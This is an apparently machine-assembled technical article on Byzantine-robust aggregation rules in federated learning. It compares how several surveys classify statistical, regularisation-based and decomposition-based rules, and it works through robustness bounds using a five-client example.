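# Byzantine-robust aggregation rules in federated learning: statistical, regularisation-based and decomposition-based classes

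## Federated learning, Byzantine clients and why averaging fails

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, without collecting the data in one place. The parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model for a while on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. The photographs and typed messages on phones are useful for training, but they are private and there are a great many of them.

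A client update is the vector that a client sends to the server after local training. The aggregation rule is the function the server uses to combine all the updates into one change to the model. In the original method, it is a weighted average. A Byzantine-robust aggregation rule replaces the average with a function that prevents a few faulty or hostile clients from shifting the result arbitrarily. Researchers have built such rules from order statistics and distances, penalties in the training objective, and factorisations of the matrix of updates.

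### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, and a round of federated averaging (FedAvg), the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, has four steps:

1. The server picks a random subset of clients and sends them the current model parameters, $w_t$.
2. Each of these clients runs stochastic gradient descent on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss, moves the parameters a short step against that gradient, and repeats, usually going through its data several times.
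3. The client sends its new parameters $w_{t+1}^{i}$ to the server. The data stay where they are.
4. The server averages the parameters, weighting client $i$ by its number of training examples, $m_i$.

With $n$ clients in the round and $m = \sum_i m_i$ examples among them, the last step is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{m_i}{m}\, w_{t+1}^{i}.$$

It is often handier to work with the change each client made, $x_i = w_{t+1}^{i} - w_t$. The weights add up to one, so the same step becomes

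$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{m_i}{m}\, x_i,$$

and if all clients hold equally many examples, the server simply adds the mean of the updates to the old model.

It isn't obvious that averaging the parameters of neural networks should work. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-recognition models gave a bad model if the two had started from different random parameters, but if they had started from the same ones, the average did better on the full training set than either parent. FedAvg gives every client the same starting point in every round, and it needed 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds than a baseline in which each client computes one gradient per round. Their paper mentions clients that send corrupted updates only in a list of practical problems beyond its scope.

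### Byzantine clients

A Byzantine client may send the server anything. The term comes from distributed computing and covers accidents as well as malice. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) lists software and hardware bugs, poisoned data and malicious players among the causes. Of the $n$ clients, $f$ are Byzantine and the other $n-f$ are honest, which means only that they follow the protocol, even if their data are unusual. The server does not know which clients are Byzantine, but most rules assume that it knows at least an upper bound on $f$.

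The usual threat model is deliberately pessimistic. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) assume that the server is reliable, but that Byzantine clients can collude and know both the aggregation rule and the vectors that all the other clients send. Few real attackers would know so much, but a rule that withstands this attacker also withstands weaker ones, including one who can only tamper with a client's training data, because bad data affect the server only through the client's update.

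It is less clear how large $f$ is in practice. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) found two attacker models in the literature. Some papers assume the attacker takes over real devices, which is expensive, and so put the malicious share below 1%. Others assume the attacker registers fake clients, for example with phone emulators, and put it above 10%. Both figures are modelling assumptions, not measurements of attacks on deployed systems.

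The share of Byzantine clients in the whole population can also be misleading, because the server samples only some clients in each round. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, start from the extreme case of one client per round. If a tenth of all clients are Byzantine, the chance that 100 such rounds include no Byzantine client is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. With somewhat larger samples, the risk of a Byzantine majority in some round is still high. The $n$ and $f$ that matter to an aggregation rule are therefore the client counts in a single round.

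### Broken models and backdoors

In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to lower the model's overall accuracy or stop training from converging. In a targeted attack, the attacker usually tries to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on chosen inputs and leaves ordinary accuracy intact. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) gives the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds. The attacker may make the error depend on a small visual mark added to the picture, or may make the model mislabel every green car. Some attacks are hard to classify, such as one that spares only a small group of users, but most work treats the two types separately.

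Researchers designed Byzantine-robust aggregation for untargeted attacks. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* treats Byzantine attacks as the worst case of untargeted attack, and more recent work such as *FedGraM* (2025) still presents robust aggregation as a defence against untargeted attacks. Robust aggregation performs worse against backdoors, and the survey *Advancements in Federated Learning* (2023) cites experiments in which Byzantine-resilient rules were not robust to targeted poisoning.

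A Byzantine client can send any update, including one that plants a backdoor. A robust rule keeps the aggregate close to the honest average, but a backdoor may need only a small displacement from that average. Backdoored updates can look and behave much like ordinary ones, and overall accuracy does not reveal the backdoor.

### One client can set the mean to any value

Blanchard and colleagues proved that no linear combination of the updates, with fixed non-zero weights, can tolerate even one Byzantine client. The proof amounts to solving one equation. Take the plain mean, let client $n$ be Byzantine, and let $U$ be whatever vector the attacker would like the server to compute. The attacker needs

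$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} x_i + x_n\right) = U, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_n = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} x_i.$$

Nothing in the protocol prevents the client from sending this vector.

A small example shows the arithmetic, and it will serve for comparing other rules later. Five clients each send an update to a model with two parameters:

| Client | Update |
|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | (1.0, 1.0) |
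| 2 (honest) | (1.2, 0.8) |
| 3 (honest) | (0.8, 1.1) |
| 4 (honest) | (1.0, 1.1) |
| 5 (Byzantine) | (6.0, −4.0) |
| Mean of the four honest updates | (1.0, 1.0) |
| Mean of all five | (2.0, 0.0) |

The honest updates sum to (4.0, 4.0). To make the mean (2.0, 0.0), an attacker must send 5 × (2.0, 0.0) − (4.0, 4.0) = (6.0, −4.0). The first parameter then moves twice as far as it should, and the second doesn't move. To reverse training with a mean of (−1.0, −1.0), the attacker would send (−9.0, −9.0).

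More honest clients do not cure this. Suppose the Byzantine client has weight $\lambda$ in the average and the honest clients' own average is $h$. The attacker then sends

$$x = h + \frac{U - h}{\lambda}.$$

With 1,000 equally weighted clients, $\lambda$ is 1/1,000, so the attacker has to send a vector 1,000 times as far from $h$ as the target is. This is no harder for the attacker, because a vector may have any length. In FedAvg the weight is $m_i/m$, and if the server doesn't verify the $m_i$ that a client reports, the client can also raise its weight by overstating how much data it holds.

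An attacker who cannot see the other updates will miss the exact target but can still destroy the model by sending an enormous update, as Mozaffari and colleagues note. They also wrote in 2024 that averaging was the only rule federated applications had implemented in practice, because it is efficient.

Blanchard and colleagues point out that the server could exclude the Byzantine client by setting its weight to zero, but only if it knew which client that was. The server can instead aggregate nonlinearly, computing $w_{t+1} = w_t + A(x_1, \dots, x_n)$, where $A$ is a nonlinear function that responds less to extreme inputs than the mean does.

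### Why the server cannot simply check

In the five-client example, the attack is easy to spot because the Byzantine update has length 7.2, while the honest ones have lengths between 1.3 and 1.5. A careful attacker would avoid such a contrast. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes attackers who give their updates the same distribution as correct ones to escape detection.

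Federated learning is designed to prevent the server from inspecting the data behind a suspicious update. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) write in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* that the server has no access to clients' data and no control over the clients. It cannot repeat a client's training to check whether the update is genuine. Even innocent faults stay hidden, such as a preprocessing bug that inverts the pixels of every image on a device.

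Some systems also hide the updates through secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update. This protects privacy but prevents the server from comparing updates. It also makes many robust rules hard to run, because they are non-linear and the protocol is designed to compute sums.

Honest clients hold different data, so their updates differ even without an attack. This is a deeper difficulty, because it would remain even if the server had unlimited time to study every update. The differences in data are called heterogeneity, and such data are also called non-IID, meaning they are not independent draws from one common distribution. McMahan and colleagues counted this among the defining properties of federated learning, since the data on one person's phone do not represent the population.

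Suppose instead that client 5 in the example is honest, and is perhaps the only hospital that treats some rare disease. The honest mean is now (2.0, 0.0), which the plain average returns exactly, while a rule that discards client 5 and returns (1.0, 1.0) is wrong by about 1.4. The server receives the same five vectors whether client 5 is honest or Byzantine, so no function of those vectors alone can return the right answer in both cases.

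Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, showed that the median can badly misrepresent clients whose data differ. In their simplest case, an odd number of clients hold values that alternate between −1 and +1. With 101 clients, 51 of them at −1, the mean is about −0.01 but the median is −1, so the median ignores the 50 clients at +1.

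They then trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 20 clients, no attackers, and some digits much rarer than others. When every client drew from the same distribution, plain averaging reached 98.79% accuracy and the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each parameter separately, reached 97.72%. When the clients' data differed, averaging reached 98.75% and the median fell to 80.36%. They say a drop of this kind corresponds to learning only the two or three most common digits. Centred clipping, another robust rule in the same comparison, still reached 98.78%, so the loss depends on the rule and is not inevitable with robust aggregation.

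An attacker can exploit the same weakness without sending anything abnormal. In the mimic attack of Karimireddy and colleagues, every Byzantine client copies the update of one chosen honest client. With 5 Byzantine clients among 25, that client's update is counted six times. The server can't filter out the copies by inspecting them, since each matches an honest update. On heterogeneous data, the median scored 64.27% under this attack, while plain averaging scored 92.73%. Clients with rare data are most at risk, a problem that *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* lists as a conflict between robustness and fairness.

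### Heterogeneity and the breakdown point

The breakdown point of an aggregation rule is the largest fraction of Byzantine clients it can tolerate before they can move its output without limit. The mean has a breakdown point of zero. No rule can exceed one half, because once Byzantine clients are as numerous as honest ones, the server has no basis for preferring either group.

Heterogeneity lowers the ceiling further, and showing by how much requires a measure of it. Write $L_i$ for the loss of honest client $i$ on its own data, $\mathcal{H}$ for the set of honest clients and $L_{\mathcal{H}}$ for their average loss. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues assume that for every value of the parameters $w$

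$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{H}} \left\| \nabla L_i(w) - \nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}(w) \right\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2 \left\| \nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}(w) \right\|^2.$$

The left side is the spread of the honest gradients. $G$ limits this spread where the average gradient is zero, and $B$ controls how much the limit grows as the average gradient gets larger.

Earlier analyses mostly used $G$ alone, which fails on very simple problems. For example, two honest clients might train a single parameter $w$, with gradients $w$ and 0. The spread is $w^2/4$, which exceeds any fixed cap once $w$ is large enough. The squared average gradient is also $w^2/4$, so the condition holds with $B = 1$.

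Under this condition the breakdown point of training as a whole, whatever algorithm the server uses, is

$$\frac{1}{2 + B^2}.$$

The threshold $1/(2+B^2)$ is one half when $B = 0$ and one third when $B = 1$. The proof again uses two scenarios that the server cannot tell apart. One group of $f$ clients pulls the model strongly towards a distant point, another group of $f$ pulls it just as strongly towards the origin, and the remaining $n - 2f$ pull it weakly towards the origin. Either of the strong groups could be the Byzantine one, so any model the server chooses is wrong in at least one scenario. A larger $B$ allows the remaining clients to pull more weakly and the distant point to lie further away. Once $f/n$ reaches the threshold, that point can be arbitrarily far away, and the error is unbounded.

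In the five-client example, $f/n$ is 0.2, so a single Byzantine client is too many when $B^2$ is 3 or more. The server cannot determine $B$ from the updates, because $B$ describes only the honest clients and the server does not know which clients those are.

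## The three classes and how published surveys draw them

A robust rule has to limit the influence of any update that could be malicious. The three classes differ in the operation they use to do this.

A statistical rule computes a robust estimate of the centre of the updates. For the five clients above, the coordinate-wise median, a simple example, returns (1.0, 1.0), which is the mean of the honest clients' updates, even though client 5 sent (6.0, −4.0).

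A regularisation-based rule adds a penalty to the training objective. In RSA (Byzantine-Robust Stochastic Aggregation), the penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute differences between a client's parameters and the shared ones, and its gradient does not grow as these differences grow.

A decomposition-based rule factorises the matrix of updates, which has one row per client and one column per parameter (five by two in the example). DnC (Divide and Conquer) uses a singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the updates vary most. It uses these directions to give each client an outlier score, then removes the clients with the highest scores.

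Many rules, including DnC, discard some updates and average the rest. Treating discarding as the limiting operation would group very different rules together, so their class depends on the computation that selects which updates to discard. Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, selects by distance, keeping only the update closest to its neighbours, while DnC selects by the factors of the matrix.

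A server can combine the classes, for example by removing outliers with DnC and then taking the median of the remaining updates. The classes differ in what they require of clients. A server can replace the mean with a median or DnC without changing what clients do, but RSA requires honest clients to train on a new objective.

### Six published schemes

Most authors who classify robust rules sort them by criteria other than these three classes. Two of the six schemes compared here come from the surveys by Zhang and colleagues and Raj P V and colleagues. The third is from *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2021), which combines a survey with a new attack. The fourth is from *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which covers every stage from client selection to the released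 model. The last two are from research papers, *FLGuard* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2024) and *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which briefly classify earlier rules before presenting their own work.

| Source | Classes of robust aggregation | What the authors keep apart |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Geometric-based; regularisation-based | Byzantine detection; hybrid mechanisms |
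| Li and colleagues | Statistical; performance-based; clustering-based; training-function optimisation | Anomaly detection |
| Shi and colleagues | Distance; performance; statistics; target optimisation | Nothing: all four are principles for anomaly detection |
| Zhao and colleagues | Distance; statistics; performance | Preprocessing of updates |
| Lee and colleagues | Statistics; validation; learning | Nothing |
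| Raj P V and colleagues | Outcome-centric; security-centric | Defensive strategies, in a second taxonomy |

Some of these names mean nearly the same thing. Performance-based and validation-based rules both test updates, usually against a small trusted dataset. Target optimisation and training-function optimisation both mean changing the loss, and RSA is in both groups. Learning-based rules train a separate model to recognise malicious updates. Clustering-based rules sort the updates into groups, and some use only the largest group.

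Raj P V and colleagues instead divide strategies into outcome-centric and security-centric. Outcome-centric strategies aim to produce a good model despite false updates. Security-centric strategies use encryption, blockchains or secure hardware to stop outsiders from reading the updates or tampering with the aggregation. A server can use both, and may need to, because secure hardware that averages the five example updates still produces (2.0, 0.0).

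Within the outcome-centric half, statistical aggregators and regularised losses belong to the same "objective-oriented" group. The label suits regularised losses better, since taking a median does not change the training objective. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the updates, appears both as a statistical aggregator and as a method for evaluating clients.

### Distances and statistics

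The next table shows where five of the schemes place some well-known rules. Zeno scores an update by its size and by how far it would lower the loss on a small trusted dataset, and Zeno++ is a version for clients that report at different times. FLTrust compares each update with one the server computes from its own trusted data. AFA (Adaptive Federated Averaging) weights clients by the estimated quality of their updates, and FoolsGold gives low weights to clients whose updates are too similar. A dash means the scheme does not classify the rule.

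| Rule | Zhang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Geometric | Statistical | Distance | Distance | Statistics |
| Coordinate-wise median | Geometric | Statistical | Statistics | Statistics | – |
| RSA | Regularisation | Training function | Target optimisation | – | – |
| Zeno or Zeno++ | Regularisation | Performance | Performance | Performance | – |
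| FLTrust | Hybrid | Performance | Performance | Performance | Validation |
| AFA | Regularisation | Statistical | Statistics | – | – |
| FoolsGold | Detection | Statistical | Distance | Distance | – |
| DnC | – | – | – | – | Statistics |

The disagreement over Krum is mostly about terminology. Shi et al. and Zhao et al. distinguish distance-based rules from those based on statistics such as the median, and the other authors do not.

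The separation between distance-based and statistics-based rules is hard to maintain. Shi and colleagues define the geometric median by its distances to the updates, yet list it as statistics-based. They also classify Bulyan as statistics-based, although it first selects updates with a method such as Krum, which they call distance-based. Bulyan then applies a trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Distances and order statistics are both ways to estimate a centre, so rules that use either belong in a single class when grouped by their limiting operation.

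### The regularisation class and the dispute over AFA

Published work clearly supports treating regularisation as a class. Zhang and colleagues use that name, while Li and colleagues and Shi and colleagues call much the same class "optimisation". It is less clear which rules belong to the class.

Zhang and colleagues group AFA and Zeno++ with RSA. By their own description, AFA estimates the quality of each client's updates and adjusts that client's weight in the average. This involves no penalty on the training objective. Zeno++ has a penalty term, but the server uses it to judge updates, and it is not part of the objective that the clients minimise.

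Li and colleagues add one rule that adjusts the learning rate and another that uses a Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. If the server uses this loss to find the point that best fits the updates, the rule is statistical because it estimates a centre.

RSA is therefore the only rule that all three surveys put in the class. Shi and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other work of its kind.

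Their description of RSA, like that of Li and colleagues, mentions the penalty that keeps clients' models close to the shared one but omits that the server also uses this penalty in its own step. The server's use of it is important because it limits the influence even of clients that ignore the protocol. FedProx has a similar term for clients, and Zhang and colleagues list it as a remedy for heterogeneous data. But a Byzantine client can ignore that term in its own training, and a server that averages the results has no protection against what that client sends.

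AFA is therefore not regularisation-based. The statistical label, which Shi and colleagues and Li and colleagues prefer, fits better, but only partly. As Shi and colleagues describe the rule, the server measures the cosine similarity between each client's model and the global model, then discards clients by comparing their similarities with the mean and median of all the similarities. This cut-off is statistical, but it applies to one number per client, and the server still averages the remaining updates with adaptive weights. AFA has more in common with other rules that estimate how trustworthy each client is, and these fall outside the three classes.

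The label matters because readers infer a rule's properties from its class. Zhang and colleagues write that regularisation-based methods usually perform better than geometric ones. They mark AFA and RSA as robust to heterogeneous data, but not Zeno++ or any of the geometric rules. However, their mark for "no" can also mean that nobody has studied the question. Shi and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about two of the same rules, listing AFA as suitable only for IID data and the median as suitable for both IID and non-IID data.

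Karimireddy and colleagues measured an accuracy loss for the median on heterogeneous data, which supports the more pessimistic verdict on that rule. Removing AFA and Zeno++ from the regularisation class leaves only RSA, so the general claim about that class becomes much narrower.

### FoolsGold as an aggregation rule and as a detector

FoolsGold is harder to classify. It assumes that fake clients controlled by one attacker send updates that point in nearly the same direction. Shi and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues group it with Krum, which also compares clients with one another. But Krum treats close neighbours as a sign that an update is honest, while FoolsGold treats them as a sign of an attack.

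In the five-client example, the honest clients' updates have cosine similarities between 0.94 and 1.00 with one another, while client 5's similarity to any of them is below 0.4. A rule that treats similarity as a sign of attack, using only this round's updates, would penalise the four honest clients and not client 5. This is expected, because FoolsGold was not designed for a lone attacker.

Shi and colleagues rate FoolsGold's accuracy under attack as medium when the server uses it alone, and high when the server combines it with Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several selected updates. The improvement is consistent with the two rules catching different attackers. FoolsGold does not estimate a centre, so it is not a statistical rule in the sense used here, although Li and colleagues list it as one.

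Zhang and colleagues call FoolsGold a detector, although they define detection as identifying and excluding malicious updates, and FoolsGold lowers weights instead. The difference is small in practice if a weight is close to zero.

How a survey draws the classes also depends on how broadly it uses the word "detection". Shi and colleagues describe even the median as relying on a principle for anomaly detection. Raj P V and colleagues write that robust aggregation does not require the server to identify hostile clients. This describes the median more accurately, because the median never produces a list of suspected clients.

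### Factorisation without a class of its own

None of the six schemes has a class for rules that factorise the matrix of updates, but such methods appear under other headings in three of them:

- Lee and colleagues list DnC as statistic-based, next to the trimmed mean, and note that its outlier scores come from a singular value decomposition.
- Shi and colleagues list a rule named MAB-RFL as distance-based. It applies principal component analysis, a close relative of singular value decomposition that keeps only the directions of greatest variation, and can then cluster the updates in that smaller space.
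- Li and colleagues list a rule named DAFLA as clustering-based and give principal component analysis as its technique.

Each of these choices is defensible. Principal component analysis is a standard statistical tool, and the final decision in MAB-RFL may come from clustering, so MAB-RFL is decomposition-based only in a loose sense. DnC is more clearly decomposition-based because its scores come directly from the factorisation.

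It makes sense to group decomposition-based methods together because a factorisation derives the directions to examine from the updates themselves. Attackers who all push the same way can stand out along one of these directions even if none of their updates is unusually far from the rest. By contrast, a coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately, and a Euclidean distance adds up the differences over all parameters with equal weight.

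The statistical, regularisation-based and decomposition-based classes combine categories from several sources. The statistical class merges groups that some surveys keep separate, the regularisation class follows Zhang and colleagues but has a stricter condition for membership, and the decomposition class collects methods that the surveys put in other categories.

The division also leaves out many algorithms. Li and colleagues list 30 robust aggregation algorithms, of which 11 are statistical, 3 change the training function, 9 are performance-based and 7 are clustering-based. Most of the 16 in the last two groups fit none of the three classes.

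### Whole vectors, reference data and memory

Much of the disagreement arises because each rule has several properties and different authors classify by different ones. AFA, for example, has a similarity measure, a cut-off and a set of weights. Some properties occur in more than one class and are worth recording separately.

Lee and colleagues distinguish dimension-wise rules, which treat each parameter separately, from vector-wise rules, which accept or reject a client's whole update. Suppose client 5 sends (6.0, 1.0). A trimmed mean that removes the largest and smallest value of each parameter drops the 6.0 and may well keep the 1.0, while a vector-wise filter that rejects the client drops both. The dimension-wise rule discards less useful information if the client is honest and unusual in only one parameter, but it can also let through the inconspicuous part of an attack.

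Some statistical rules work on whole updates and others on single parameters. Bulyan does both, starting with whole updates. RSA's penalty acts on each parameter separately, while DnC removes whole updates.

The choice also affects running time. For $n$ clients and $d$ parameters, Shi and colleagues give Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum, a running time of order $n^2 d$, because it compares every pair of clients. They give the coordinate-wise median a running time of order $nd \log n$. With 1,000 clients, $n^2$ is a million and $n \log_2 n$ is about 10,000, so Multi-Krum takes roughly 100 times as long as the median if constant factors are equal. RFA, which approximates the geometric median, also works with whole vectors, but they give it a running time of order $nd$, since it measures distances to a candidate centre and not between all pairs.

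Rules also differ in whether they need reference data, a small trusted dataset held by the server. Most rules in performance-based and validation-based classes do, but Li and colleagues' performance-based class includes one rule in which clients test each other's models and another that generates its own test data.

A server with reference data can tolerate half or more of its clients being Byzantine, because it can use the data to decide which group of clients to trust. Shi and colleagues list no limit on the number of attackers for Zeno or FLTrust, which use such data, but a limit of under 50% for Krum's variant and the median.

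They also list no limit for FoolsGold and RSA, which use no reference data, so those entries need other explanations. FoolsGold can tolerate a malicious majority only if the attackers' updates resemble one another. RSA limits each client's influence on the model, but many malicious clients can still shift it in the same direction.

Li and colleagues note that FLTrust needs a clean, IID reference dataset, but in federated learning the server often has no data at all.

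Rules also differ in whether they use information from earlier rounds, although none of the six schemes has a heading for this. The median and Krum use only the current round's updates. FLDetector, which Zhang and colleagues class as a detector, checks whether a client's updates are consistent over several rounds. Shi and colleagues describe a rule that combines a trimmed mean with a moving average over the global models of two successive rounds. Zhao and colleagues include RESAM, which uses momentum (a running average of past gradients), among the statistical methods.

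Memory gives the server more evidence about each client, but an attacker can exploit it. Li and colleagues describe an on-off attack in which a client behaves honestly until it has a good reputation, sends harmful updates for a while, and then behaves honestly again to win the reputation back.

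## What a robustness guarantee says

A rule's class describes how the rule limits a client's influence, but not how far its output can be from the honest mean. The breakdown point doesn't determine that distance either. No attacker can move the output of a rule that always returns (0, 0), but a server using it would never learn anything. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, point out that classical work in robust statistics concentrated on keeping estimates finite under attack, not on their quality. One of their examples is a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. Even without an attacker, the median stays about 0.24 below the mean however many honest clients draw from the distribution.

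Researchers have therefore looked for definitions that also limit the size of the error.

### A step in roughly the right direction

Blanchard and colleagues treat each update as a noisy estimate of the gradient. They assume that the honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, whose mean is the true gradient $g$. A rule $A$ is $(\alpha, f)$-Byzantine resilient, for an angle $\alpha$ of at least 0° and less than 90°, if it meets two conditions whatever the $f$ Byzantine clients send. The main one is

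$$\langle \mathbb{E}[A],\, g \rangle \;\ge\; (1 - \sin\alpha)\,\|g\|^2 \;>\; 0.$$

The left side is the inner product of the average output and the true gradient. It is positive when the two vectors point less than 90° apart, so a short enough step against the output lowers the loss on average. The other condition limits random variation by requiring that, for $r = 2, 3, 4$, the expected value of $\|A\|^r$ is at most a linear combination of products of the honest estimates' moments, where the orders in each product add up to $r$.

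Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum meets both conditions if $2f + 2 < n$ and the gradient is longer than $\eta$ times the standard deviation of an honest update, where

$$\eta^2 = 2(q + 2) + \frac{2f\,\big(q + f(q + 1)\big)}{q - f} \qquad\text{with}\qquad q = n - f - 2.$$

With five clients, one of them Byzantine, $\eta$ is about 4.2, and with 100 clients, ten of them Byzantine, it is about 21. The noise falls only with the square root of the batch size, so offsetting this increase takes about 24 times as many examples per client. Near a minimum, the gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise remains, so the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also assumes that all clients draw their data from a single distribution, so it does not cover heterogeneous data.

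### A bound on the distance from the honest mean

In their work on bucketing, Karimireddy and colleagues compare the output directly with the honest mean $\bar{x}_{\mathcal{H}}$. Let $\delta$ be the fraction of Byzantine clients, and let $\rho^2$ be an upper limit on the expected squared distance between any two honest updates. A rule is a $(\delta_{\max}, c)$-agnostic robust aggregator if, for every $\delta \le \delta_{\max} < 1/2$,

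$$\mathbb{E}\,\|A - \bar{x}_{\mathcal{H}}\|^2 \;\le\; c\,\delta\,\rho^2.$$

The expected squared error is at most a constant times the Byzantine share $\delta$ times the disagreement among honest clients, $\rho^2$. This bound holds for heterogeneous data and doesn't require the gradient to have a large norm. An agnostic rule may use $\delta$ but not $\rho^2$, which keeps changing during training. An earlier definition by the same researchers didn't require the rule to be agnostic.

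If there are no Byzantine clients, the definition allows no error. The median does not meet this requirement, as the earlier example of clients alternating between −1 and +1 shows.

A definition of this kind lets researchers prove convergence once for many rules. In *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) use a close variant to analyse a server that computes the clients' weights from compressed copies of their updates. Compression multiplies the bound on the Byzantine error by $(1+\epsilon)/(1-\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the relative distortion of squared lengths. A 10% distortion raises the bound by 22%. Their proof covers rules that weight whole updates by distance, but not coordinate-wise rules, because compression mixes the coordinates.

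A bound on an expected value permits bad results in individual rounds. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) avoids this with $(f, \lambda)$-resilient averaging, which requires that the error never exceed $\lambda$ times the largest distance between two honest updates. But one unusual honest client can make that distance very large.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, kept the requirement that the bound always hold and replaced the largest distance with an average. For $f < n/2$, a rule is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for any vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and every subset $S$ of $n - f$ clients,

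$$\|A(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_S\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \|x_i - \bar{x}_S\|^2,$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the mean of the updates in $S$. In words, the squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the spread of the honest updates. The number $\kappa$ is the robustness coefficient, and smaller is better. A rule that satisfies this definition also satisfies the two before it, with $\lambda = \sqrt{\kappa/2}$ and $c = \kappa n / 2f$.

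### The bound on five clients

In the five-client example, the honest mean is (1.0, 1.0). The four honest updates have squared distances from this mean of 0, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.01, so the spread is 0.14 / 4 = 0.035.

For $n = 5$ and $f = 1$, Allouah and colleagues' proof gives the coordinate-wise median a $\kappa$ of about 7.1. Its squared error is therefore at most 7.1 × 0.035 = 0.25, so its output lies within 0.50 of (1.0, 1.0) whatever update client 5 sends. Its actual error here is zero. The trimmed mean has a $\kappa$ of about 2.7, which allows an error of up to 0.31, and its output, (1.07, 0.97), is off by 0.07. The plain mean is off by 1.41, and no finite $\kappa$ covers it because client 5 can move it any distance.

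Using the average spread makes a real difference even in this example. Resilient averaging bounds the error in terms of the largest distance between two honest updates, which here is 0.5, between clients 2 and 3. The corresponding bound would allow the median an error of 0.94.

The definition covers every subset of $n - f$ updates because the server has no way to identify the honest subset. Suppose client 1 is Byzantine and client 5 is the hospital with rare patients. The honest updates are then those of clients 2 to 5, with a mean of (2.25, −0.25) and a spread of 9.4. The median still returns (1.0, 1.0), which is 1.8 from the honest mean. The bound holds, but it would have allowed an error of 8.2, so even a proven guarantee does little to limit where the output can be when honest clients disagree this much.

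### How small κ can be

No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. Allouah and colleagues prove this with an example in which clients send numbers instead of vectors, where $n - f$ clients send 0 and the other $f$ send 1.

1. The clients that sent 0 might be the honest ones. Their spread is zero, so the definition allows no error and the rule must return exactly 0.
2. The honest subset might also contain all $f$ clients that sent 1 and $n - 2f$ of those that sent 0. Its mean is $f/(n-f)$, so the squared error of returning 0 is $f^2/(n-f)^2$.
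3. The spread of that subset is $f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2$. Dividing the squared error by the spread gives $f/(n-2f)$.

A robust rule must return the honest clients' value when they all send the same one. If half the clients send 0, the other half send 1, and half or more could be Byzantine, either group could contain all the honest clients, so the rule would have to return both 0 and 1.

The table gives the coefficients that Allouah and colleagues proved for four common rules, and their values in three cases. The Krum entry is for a slightly modified version that tolerates any $f < n/2$.

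| Rule | Proven κ | n = 5, f = 1 | n = 100, f = 10 | n = 100, f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $\frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 2.67 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Krum | $6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 8.00 | 6.75 | 6.06 |
| Geometric median | $4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 7.11 | 5.06 | 4.08 |
| Coordinate-wise median | $4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 7.11 | 5.06 | 4.08 |
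| Lower bound for any rule | $\frac{f}{n-2f}$ | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The entries are upper limits on each rule's error, so a smaller entry doesn't prove that a rule will have a smaller error than another on a given set of updates. But the last column does reflect a real difference, because the trimmed mean's coefficient falls towards zero as Byzantine clients become rare, while those of the medians and Krum do not.

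Suppose 50 honest clients send −1, another 50 send +1, and one Byzantine client sends +1. The honest values have mean 0 and spread 1. Both medians and Krum return +1, so their $\kappa$ must be at least 1. A trimmed mean that drops one value from each end returns about 0.01.

### Choosing f

Many rules, including Krum and the trimmed mean, need a value for $f$, which the server has to guess. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) studies what happens when the guess, $\hat{f}$, is wrong.

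If it is too low, there may be no guarantee at all. A trimmed mean that drops one value from each end will average in the second of two enormous values. If the guess is too high, the rule stays robust, but its coefficient can't be lower than

$$\frac{\hat{f}}{n - f - \hat{f}}.$$

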